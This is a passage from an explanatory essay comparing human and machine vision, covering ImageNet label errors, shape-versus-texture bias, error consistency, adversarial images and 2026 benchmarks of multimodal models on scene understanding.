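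The five people were equally accurate on both sets, while every network did worse on the new one, ImageNetV2. Bad labels can't easily explain this, because Shankar and colleagues had relabelled both sets. Five people is a small group, but their results suggest that in 2020 the machines' strength was naming animals, and that people were less affected by a change of photographs.

Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the mistakes that a few of the best networks still made. These networks were right about 97% of the time when any correct label counted. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes turned out to be correct, but about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, or roughly one photograph in 80. This rate is low, but these mistakes matter most in a comparison with people, since a person would be unlikely to make them. The team collected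 68 serious mistakes into a small test called ImageNet-Major.

### Chairs on their sides

Photographs on the web tend to show objects the usual way up and in their usual places. A network could therefore do well on ImageNet partly by learning that chairs stand on floors. Andrei Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet in 2019 to remove this help. They asked online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand. The pictures include, for example, a chair lying on its side. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own photographs.

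Larger networks and more varied training data have narrowed the gap. Of the two 2021 networks compared earlier, the largest vision transformer from Zhai and colleagues still scored about 20 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. CLIP lost only about 4 points, from 76.2% on ImageNet to 72.3% on ObjectNet. (The higher ImageNet score given earlier for CLIP came from a version with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. The version tested on ObjectNet didn't have that layer.) But CLIP still misnamed more than a quarter of the ObjectNet photographs, while people can usually recognise a familiar chair even when it is on its side.

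### Current models on corrected labels

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, in August 2026. They had seven trained annotators go through all 50,000 validation photographs, with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs have more than one correct label. One, labelled "computer mouse", also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are ImageNet categories.

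The team then tested a range of systems, allowing one guess per photograph and leaving out the photographs with no valid label. The last column below covers 2,763 photographs that have exactly one correct label, where ImageNet had given a different one:

| System | Original labels | Corrected labels | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
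| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

EVA-02 is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's categories. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal models, language models that also take images as input. EVA-02 leads overall but does worst on images whose original label was wrong, probably because it learned ImageNet's labeling conventions, including some of the errors.

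A multimodal model has to answer in words, and its score depends heavily on how the tester handles them, so GPT-5.4's lower score does not show that it is much worse than EVA-02 at recognizing objects. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on 625 of the ImageNet categories. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 names, and 62.0% when it could answer freely and software matched the answer to the nearest category. GPT-4o did better with the list. Every model scored well on multiple-choice questions, but replacing random wrong options with ones that are easily confused with the right answer cut accuracy by 10 to 15%.

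Neither study gives a human score, because people supplied the answers used for scoring. But Kisel and colleagues had their annotators re-examine difficult photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, without telling them which answers came from the model. In about half the cases, the annotators either adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. People still did somewhat better, since only they were right in the other half, and they kept their own answers where they added the model's. However, the model's answers often led them to revise their labels, even though they were trained, had studied the categories and could look things up, and the model was already nearly two years old.

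There is only indirect evidence of how accurately 2026 models name the objects in ObjectNet. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 on 18,574 of its photographs to look for bad labels. The two models gave the same answer on 11,916 photographs, and that answer matched the label 91% of the time. Both models therefore matched the label on about 58% of all the photographs, so each model's own score is at least that high and could be much higher.

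The team estimates from the same data that at least 436 of the ObjectNet labels are wrong. This assumes that the two models agree on a wrong answer no more often on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, which is doubtful because an odd angle could easily lead both models to the same wrong answer. The workers also knew what they were photographing, so some of those 436 cases are probably the models' mistakes.

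### When the name is rare

Volkov's annotators found that an ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from the viper. They confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. For such a picture, knowing where it was taken may help more than examining it more closely.

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,500 questions that ask for the exact name of something in a picture, such as a bird, a landmark, a video game character or a model of phone. The pictures contain no text that gives away the answer. Answers must be as specific as the question requires, so calling a Bichon Frise a "dog" counts as wrong. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 47.4% correctly. Kimi K2.5 scored 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. Moonshot AI, which created the test, also makes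 Kimi.

These scores are low partly because the team deliberately chose questions that were hard for models. It tried the candidate questions on five leading models, threw out every question that all five answered correctly, and then removed some of the other easy ones at random. None of the five models got the right answer on 28% of the questions in the finished test, so a model from that panel could hardly score above 72%. The test is useful for comparing models, but a score of 47% does not mean that a model can name only half of what it sees.

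To answer "chestnut shortwing", a model has to make out the bird's shape and colouring and also know the name of the species. Somebody who had never heard of the species could describe the bird accurately and pick out another photograph of it, but still fail the question. A test of sight alone might show several birds and ask which two belong to the same species. WorldVQA doesn't provide example pictures for comparison, whereas the ImageNet annotators of 2014 had 13 for each category.

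Zhou and colleagues have evidence that a lack of knowledge is a large part of the difficulty. The models tended to fail on names that are rarer in a vocabulary used for training on captioned pictures, and the reviewers checked that the pictures in the hardest questions were clear. This evidence doesn't completely separate knowledge from sight, because a model trained on few examples of a bird's name has probably also been trained on few pictures of the bird, and may not have learned which of its features matter.

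The study gives no human score. Most people would probably do very badly, since the questions cover birds, handicrafts, aircraft and film stills, and about a third are in Chinese. More worryingly, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence on more than 85% of the questions, although it got over half of them wrong. People can be overconfident too, but they will usually say so if they have never seen a particular bird, such as a chestnut shortwing.

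Companies have since reported scores above 50%, which no model had reached in January. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026) lists 58.1% for a model in May, 55.98% for Kimi K2.6 and 51.0% for the newer Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 may not be worse at naming things than Kimi K2.6, because its score comes from a version of the test that forces the model to answer.

### Which people and which names

Whether machines have reached human level at naming objects depends on how specific the names have to be and which people they are compared with. People lost points on dog breeds in ImageNet, which helped machines look superhuman, whereas machines look weak on WorldVQA because they lose points on breeds and species.

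Since about 2015, the best networks have probably been better than most people at choosing an object's exact name from a long list. Volkov and colleagues write that multimodal models now routinely match or beat untrained online workers at labelling photographs. Specialists are harder to beat, and a birdwatcher may still do better than a model on birds but worse on nearly everything else.

The evidence on everyday names is older. In Shankar's 2020 study, five people named objects more accurately than the networks did. Networks have improved a great deal since, but none of the 2026 studies repeats the comparison. A fair repeat would give people and machines the same photographs, including some taken from odd angles, and accept any correct name that is specific enough for an ordinary conversation. Current models would probably come close to people on ordinary photographs, and might match them.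 Matching people would meet the narrowest part of the standard for human-level vision, though a model can give the same names as people while relying on quite different features of the picture.

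## Whether machines recognise objects the way people do

A network can identify objects in photographs as accurately as a person while relying on different features. The difference doesn't show as long as both sets of features occur together. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues call a cue a shortcut if it gives right answers on the test set but fails when conditions change.

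In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other, so a network could take a shortcut and do well just by identifying the hospital. Networks could do this almost perfectly, partly by using the metal markers that staff place beside patients to show left and right. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia network gave the higher score to the right one about 93% of the time at the two hospitals it had trained on, but only about 82% of the time at a third. Nothing in gradient descent favours lungs over markers, since using either lowers the loss.

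### A cat with an elephant's skin

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture usually indicate the same object. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and another group of colleagues separated the two by using software to repaint one picture with the surface texture of another, producing, for example, a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes other examples, including a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces.

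People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then picked one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet chose from the same list. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the surface, and worked out what share of those went to shape:

| | Decisions based on shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet | 43% |
| GoogLeNet | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% |
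| VGG-16 | 17% |

The experiment shows that these networks and people reached the same answers on ordinary photographs in different ways. Choosing "elephant" for a cat with an elephant's skin isn't exactly a mistake, because the image has no correct name.

The team then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that surface texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 made 81% of its decisions by shape, with no change to its design. This result counts against the argument in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) that convolutional networks' bias toward texture comes from their architecture and that more data won't remove it. Kayyam, who works for the chip company BrainChip, could reply with some justification that a network can prefer shape to texture without seeing shape well.

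Larger networks relied more on shape, even without training on repainted images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues described ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, about eleven times as many as the largest network in the earlier scaling study. Google trained it on about four billion images, and one version made 87% of its decisions by shape. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned Imagen, an image generator, into a classifier that made 99% of its decisions by shape, slightly more than people do.

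Those results are good news for scaling, but the data, the design and the number of weights all changed at once, so it's hard to say which of them mattered. The measure is also flawed because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the surface. A network that names the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the surface in 10 and something else in 60 gets a shape score of 75%.

A network can rely on texture without representing it the way people perceive it. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "bumpy", and had software group them by the features of 12 convolutional networks. The best grouping shared about 2.7 bits of information with the human one, while a perfect match would share about 5.5.

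### The overall outline

A more direct approach is to remove the texture and see what a network can do with the remaining shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small variations in shape and predicted people's judgements of shape on several tests where older models had mostly failed. But *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports that their networks named only about 40% of silhouettes correctly, and argues that networks use short stretches of contour, such as the curve of an ear, but have little access to how these fit together.

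Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested this idea with animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette apart and put it back together wrongly, which kept most of the local contours but changed the overall shape. People found these "Frankensteins", as Elder calls them, harder to recognise than the intact animals, while the networks did about equally well on both. This suggests that the arrangement of the parts contributed little to the networks' answers.

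Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a more recent comparison in *iScience* in 2026. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and some were patches of texture such as fur, with no outline. Others showed many small copies of an object packed together, which preserved its details but destroyed its overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. Whenever recognition depended on overall shape alone, the networks did worse than people.

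In a follow-up experiment, the team filled outlines with many small crosses. People could still easily name the cat or the butterfly, but most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "chain mail". Networks trained on pictures with text were generally closer to people than the others, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue left. In EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer*, he concludes that people's ability to use overall shape is still unmatched.

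One can quibble with the evidence from the crosses, because "chain mail" is a reasonable description of a mesh of crosses, and participants can guess that the researcher wants the name of the animal. The results with plain silhouettes are harder to explain away, because silhouettes have no texture to compete with the shape.

Other tests suggest that the weakness varies a lot between networks. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same patches, arranged to look like a different kind of object in each. A network scores only if it names both pictures correctly, so it can't succeed by recognising patches alone. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts. The best of the 86 networks tested were transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or on captioned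 pictures. Their performance collapsed when the researchers stopped distant patches from exchanging information, which is good evidence that these networks were using the arrangement.

Training on more images also seems to help. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks tried to recognise objects such as bananas and shovels from highly fragmented black-and-white pictures. The group's 2025 paper on this work, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, reported that most of the networks did barely better than chance. Only those trained on around five billion images came close to human performance.

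Changing how networks are trained can also make them see more as people do, even where changing their size may not. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human* reports that networks without feedback connections handled contours more as people do after further training on the kinds of contour that people find easiest. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, trained networks on sequences of views and information about how the viewpoint had moved. These were the first networks to match people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. This is probably the best evidence against the view that shape is out of reach for deep learning, though it required different training data from the labelled photographs used to train most of the networks in these studies.

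The contrast with people may also be less sharp than it seems. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that the brain areas thought to recognise objects did not distinguish natural pictures from scrambled ones with similar features. People notice the scrambling, so the brain must use the arrangement of features in some other way or at some other stage.

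### Equal scores, different mistakes

Each of these tests uses pictures designed to expose one particular difference. A more general method is to make pictures difficult in many ways and check whether people and machines misidentify the same ones.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people completed 85,120 trials. For twelve of the sets, the researchers removed colour, lowered the contrast, blurred or rotated the picture, added noise or made a similar change, usually at several strengths. The other five sets contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, repainted pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets. People saw each picture only briefly, so the comparison is with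 human vision at a glance.

To compare mistakes, the team used a measure called error consistency. Simply counting how often two observers are both right or both wrong would be misleading, because two accurate observers will usually agree whatever their methods. Error consistency subtracts the agreement that would occur if their mistakes were unrelated:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

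Suppose two people and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The expected agreement for any pair of them is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The actual results might look like this:

| | First person and network | First and second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 72 |
| Only the first person right | 15 | 8 |
| Only the other right | 15 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Agreement (o) | 70% | 84% |
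| Error consistency (κ) | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The person and the network agree on 70% of the pictures, hardly more than they would by chance. The two people agree on only 14 more pictures, yet their κ is eight times as large.

In the real data, people's mistakes matched other people's much more closely than they matched the networks'. The networks made similar mistakes to one another, even when their designs were quite different. Training on ten to a thousand times as many images brought networks closer to people, and CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, was among the closest. The "partial success" in the title is that networks had largely closed the gap with people in accuracy but had only narrowed it in the mistakes they made.

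Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data because they thought earlier comparisons had mixed easy images with ones too distorted to recognise. A given level of blur has no obvious equivalent level of noise, so they ranked 65 types and strengths of distortion by how much each lowered human accuracy. They then left out the distortions under which people were only guessing, because people's errors there didn't match each other's and so gave little basis for comparison with a machine's.

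Under mild distortions, networks trained on captioned pictures and convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortions, the convolutional networks fell behind. Their error consistency with people was close to zero for heavy blur and noise, while vision transformers did about as well as the networks trained on captions. How networks rank by the human-likeness of their mistakes therefore depends on how difficult the pictures are.

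One person's mistakes matched another person's much more closely than they matched any network's. Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives, so Xu and colleagues also checked how often two observers gave the same answer when both were wrong. Under mild distortions, several networks came near the human level on this measure, which suggests that some pictures mislead people and machines in the same way.

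The study tested only four people on each distortion, and the network families it covered all date from about 2022 or earlier. It therefore cannot show whether current multimodal models fail more like people.

The advantage of networks trained on captions also raises the possibility that some of what is distinctive about human mistakes comes from language and culture. In a commentary on an experiment with monkeys, Wang (2026, *Visual Categorization*) reports that the animals could apply many rules, such as animate versus inanimate, to pictures they had not seen before, but failed on categories that depend on human culture. They behaved more like networks trained on images alone than like people. Monkeys can see, so a difference from people is not always a defect of vision.

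### Changing the picture instead of the weights

Adversarial images probably show the strangest difference between how people and machines recognise objects. A network that has named a picture correctly can misname it, often with great confidence, after a change too small for a person to notice.

The usual way to make one is to run gradient descent in reverse, on the picture. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss:

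x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the picture, L is the loss for the correct label, and ε is the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value goes up or down by the same small amount. If the slopes for three pixels are 3, −2 and 0.5 and ε is 1, the attacker raises the first pixel, lowers the second and raises the third. The loss then rises by about 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5.

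In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a method for altering an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 58% confidence. After they changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Such a small change can have a large effect because a picture contains so many values. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528, and the attacker chooses the change to each one so that their effects add up. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every value affected the loss equally strongly, the attacker's change would raise the loss almost 400 times as much as random noise would typically change it.

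Adversarial examples can also mislead people who see them only briefly, though for several years it seemed obvious that people were immune. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool a group of networks, then showed them to people for about 60 to 70 milliseconds. When people misidentified a picture, the changes made them more likely to choose the label the researchers had targeted.

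In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They took a picture of an object, such as a vase, and made two altered copies, one that networks would classify as a cat and one that they would classify as a truck. They then asked people which copy looked more like a cat. Both still looked like the same vase, but people picked the "cat" copy more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

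The effect on people is a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas the networks misname the picture outright. Still, the result suggests that networks and people are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns. The comparison is unequal, because an attacker can compute exactly how small changes to each pixel affect a network's output but cannot do this for a person, so people are shown images designed to fool networks. Guo and colleagues (2022) came closer to a fair test by designing attacks for individual neurons in the visual system of monkeys. They found that these neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of networks trained to resist attacks.

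Training a network on pictures altered to fool it helps but has not solved the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues studied this training on a standard collection of tiny pictures. Their best network correctly named 74% of the altered pictures, whereas networks score close to 100% on the unaltered ones. Using scaling laws, they predicted that further scaling would slowly raise this to a ceiling of about 90%. They estimated that people would also level off at about 90%, because some of the alterations turn the picture into something else. Human performance may therefore be the limit on this test, but their curves suggest that reaching it by scaling would take a very large amount of computing.

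### Are these networks models of human vision?

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gathered much of this evidence in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Many researchers had described deep networks as the best available models of biological vision, mainly because the networks name objects accurately and predict people's errors and brain recordings better than other models do.

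Bowers and colleagues think prediction of this kind proves little, because the collections of pictures don't control which features produce the match. For example, photographs of aeroplanes usually contain a lot of sky. A network that responded only to the sky would predict fairly well when people answer "aeroplane", and nobody could tell from its score that it ignored the wings. Researchers can avoid this problem with the standard experimental method of changing one thing at a time, as in the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. When Bowers and colleagues reviewed psychology experiments of this sort, they found that deep networks accounted for almost none of the results.

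*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with replies from other researchers. Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, and that the failure of particular networks doesn't refute every hypothesis the language can express. DiCarlo and colleagues wanted critics to turn the psychological findings into tests that any model can take, so that everyone could compare models on a common scale. They also pointed out that a useful theory of vision has to produce an answer for any picture, which most theories in psychology can't do. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos accepted that current networks are inadequate as models of human object recognition but thought them useful and promising.

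On this evidence, Bowers is right about the networks he discusses, but his case is weaker against the ones that might replace them. The networks trained on several views of an object, and those that pass the anagram test, already do things that earlier ones couldn't. But if researchers can always answer a failure by proposing a different network, as the reply from Golan and colleagues allows, then the general claim that deep networks explain human vision makes no prediction of its own, and only claims about particular networks are worth testing.

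### When different mistakes matter

Bowers and colleagues criticised networks as models of people, which an engineer may not care about. The vision claim requires a machine to match people's ability, but it could use a different method to do so. It could even make different mistakes, as long as they were no more frequent or serious than people's.

It can be useful that networks and people make different mistakes. In the worked example, the person and the network were both wrong on only 5 pictures, while the two people were both wrong on 12. Someone who wanted a second opinion would therefore do better to ask the network than another person, at least if there were some way to tell which answer to believe. Steyvers and colleagues found this kind of advantage in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They combined the answers of people and networks on noisy photographs, taking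 account of how confident each was, and the combination could beat a pair of people or a pair of networks.

When a network is made more like people and improves, the likeness may not be the reason. The network that Geirhos and his colleagues trained on repainted photographs recognised objects better under several kinds of distortion, which they attributed to its use of shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi and colleagues found that the improvement came from the variety of styles in the training pictures, and that the preference for shape was a by-product.

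How a network recognises objects matters when conditions change, because shortcuts fail in unfamiliar conditions. Human-level vision, as defined here, includes those conditions. People could name the objects in the New York University silhouettes and the networks did worse, which is evidence against the networks in a way that low error consistency alone is not. In fog or at dusk, a driver or a driverless car may have only an object's outline to identify it by.

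People are also used to human mistakes and can plan around them. A driver knows that a cyclist in dark clothes is hard to see at night, but has no similar sense of what might confuse a network. Xu and colleagues say that human accuracy declines fairly steadily as pictures get worse, while a network may do very well under one distortion and fail badly under another. Geirhos and colleagues found that even networks of quite different designs tend to fail on the same pictures, so adding a second network as a check may help less than its accuracy suggests.

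## What current models see and miss in whole scenes

A system can correctly name a child, a stool and a pan and still miss that the stool is about to tip. To measure how well machines understand whole scenes, researchers now mostly test multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture in ordinary words. Three such tests came out in 2026, all built from questions that people are supposed to find easy. On two, the best model in the original study got about half the answers right. On the third, the best models got nearly everything right, but not reliably.

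### From picture to answer

It is tempting to think that a multimodal model writes itself a caption and then reasons about the caption, but usually there isn't one. Companies keep many details of their best models private. Models with published designs mostly work like this:

1. Software shrinks the picture if it is too large and cuts it into patches.
2. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the picture.
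3. Many systems then merge neighbouring patches, for example four into one, to save computation.
4. A small network converts each list to the length that the language model uses for words. If the encoder produces 1,024 numbers per patch and the language model uses 4,096, a single learned matrix of 4,096 by 1,024 is enough.
5. The language model takes in the converted patches and the words of the question as one long sequence, and produces its answer piece by piece.

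Detail can disappear at several of these steps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) asked models about a 20-minute film in which a man approaches a couple because he has noticed the woman drop her handkerchief. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered that he had noticed her peering at him through her opera glasses. Astra was given at most 500 frames of any video, or one every 2.4 seconds for this film, and a handkerchief can fall between two frames. The film is also only 320 by 240 pixels. If the encoder uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each frame has 300 patches, and a handkerchief a few pixels wide fills a small part of one.

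Processing every video frame at full size would take a lot of computation. A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 8,100 patches of that size, so 500 frames would contain about four million. The researchers shrank the frames to at most 768 pixels on the longer side, which leaves about 1,300 patches per frame. An object 20 pixels wide in the original is then 8 pixels wide, half the width of a patch.

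The encoder can also lose information that the pixels show clearly. Many encoders learned by matching pictures to captions, and captions rarely mention which way a fish is pointing or whether a chain is slack. The encoder may therefore produce very similar numbers for two pictures that differ only in such a detail, and the language model has no other information about the pictures. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which multimodal models failed to distinguish pictures with clear visible differences.

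### Puzzles for children

Chen and colleagues designed BabyVision to test sight with as little help from language and knowledge as possible. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then collected similar pictures from the internet. The test has 388 questions of 22 kinds, including following one line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow, imagining a solid shape from another side and continuing a visual pattern. Two experts checked each question independently, and the team kept it only if both agreed on the answer and the reasoning.

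Adults got 94.1% right. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and the runner-up was about 15 points behind it. In a smaller pilot study, Gemini also scored roughly 20 points below six-year-olds. These are some of the results for single kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
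| Find the different one | 87.5% | 56.3% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Find the shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% | 2.9% |
| Find the same one | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |

Each kind has only about 18 puzzles on average, so small differences within a row mean little. But the gap between adults and models is large in every row. GPT-5.2 did better than Gemini at following lines, although Gemini was far ahead overall.

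Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures. A person who could pass a university exam full of diagrams could normally trace a line with a finger too. A model can do well on MMMU and still fail at tracing lines, partly because knowledge helps answer the questions. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model could score 42.9% without seeing the pictures.

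Another possible explanation is that the models see more than they can put into words, just as people usually trace a line through a tangle without describing each bend. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions so that image and video generators could draw the answer, for instance by marking the route through a maze. The generators showed promise on tracking and spotting small differences, but were not reliable. This is weak evidence about where multimodal models go wrong, because a generator is a different system and may have kept information that a multimodal model's encoder discarded.

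BabyVision's first scores are for models that are now several versions old. A newer model might score higher because it was trained on similar puzzles, without having become much better at seeing, as with the ARC-AGI puzzles. The team collected 1,400 further puzzles to study the effect of training on them, and a developer could collect many more.

### Questions about what the picture implies

Humanity's Sixth Sense is a test of 522 questions about things that ordinary photographs and videos imply without showing directly. For example, one question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why somebody in a video stops running after a bus. There are 288 questions about photographs and 234 about videos, which are up to 28 minutes long. They cover what happened before or will happen next, how things are arranged in space, what people want or expect of each other,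 and patterns or consequences that follow from the scene.

Guo and colleagues rejected questions that needed specialist knowledge. They also tried to exclude questions that anyone could answer by enlarging part of the picture. Three rounds of reviewers then had to approve each question, and 522 of the original 3,466 remained.

Twenty people answered in their own words and got 93.1% right. Even on the 63 questions where they said they were unsure, they got 85.7%. Astra scored 53.6%, the highest of 25 models, most of which scored below 40%.

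Nearly all the models did worse on videos than on photographs, by an average of 7.3 points. Questions about people were usually the hardest: the models averaged 24.4% on them and 34.1% on the rest.

One photograph shows a wheeled robot lying upside down. When asked what would have to happen before it could move by itself, GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, answered that it would need power and a program to turn the wheels. Robots generally do need these, but somebody would have to turn this one over first. Astra was shown a team of horses pulling a plough and said that the chains were slack, when they were taut.

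The researchers also ran Astra without the pictures and videos, to check that models weren't answering from general knowledge. Its score fell to 6.6%. It answered only 4 of the 522 questions correctly on all three attempts, and many of its other correct answers were to questions with two possible answers, such as left or right. It had been told not to guess, so a model that guessed freely might have scored higher. Still, the pictures clearly matter much more here than they did for the model that answered 42.9% of MMMU correctly without them.

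### Misreading the scene or missing the point

The team sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by main cause. It attributed 53% to perception, meaning the model misread something visible, such as an object's identity, size or direction. Another 41% were failures to infer something the scene only implied, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% were reasoning errors, in which the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

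A model that sees a woman's expression clearly but misjudges what she wants has made a different kind of mistake from one that confuses her with somebody else. Better vision might help only the second model. Adding the first two figures and calling 94% of the mistakes failures of sight would hide this difference.

Failures of perception and inference are hard to separate, though. The most common cause, with 21% of the mistakes, was missing the decisive clue. Guo and colleagues count this as a failure of inference, but a model can miss a clue because it didn't see it. Counting all these cases as failures of perception would raise perception's share of the mistakes to about three quarters.

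The labels are also rough. Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Astra's answers average about 40 tokens, or a sentence or two, which is often too little to tell whether the model saw the wrong thing or reasoned badly about the right thing. For example, a wrong answer to "would it fit?" looks much the same in either case.

Models made different mistakes on photographs and videos. For photographs, 66% of the errors were perceptual. Many came from misjudging direction or size, or from treating things that overlap in the picture as touching or in line. For videos, 57% of the errors were failures of inference. Missed clues alone made up 28%, as a long video contains more that a model can miss.

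Different models also tended to fail for the same reason. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of their errors were labelled with the same cause. This suggests a weakness in how such systems are generally built or trained, rather than unrelated mistakes by particular companies.

### Letting the model look again

A person who is unsure about a video can rewind it, but the models' main scores come from a single call in which they receive the frames once and answer. Guo and colleagues also tested four models on 388 of the questions with software that let the models crop and enlarge pictures and extract new frames.

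All four models improved. With Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. With OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 28.4% to 35.8% and Astra from 54.4% to 59.3%. In the film with the handkerchief, Astra made a sheet of small frames to find the right scene, then enlarged a few seconds of it and got the answer.

Another clip showed the end of a rugby match, and the question was which team had probably won. When it answered in a single call, Opus 5 chose the team in red and black every time. With tools, it extracted frames from the first seconds after the whistle at up to eight per second, enlarged them and noticed players in white raising their arms. Its view of the video in the single call had been too coarse to show this.

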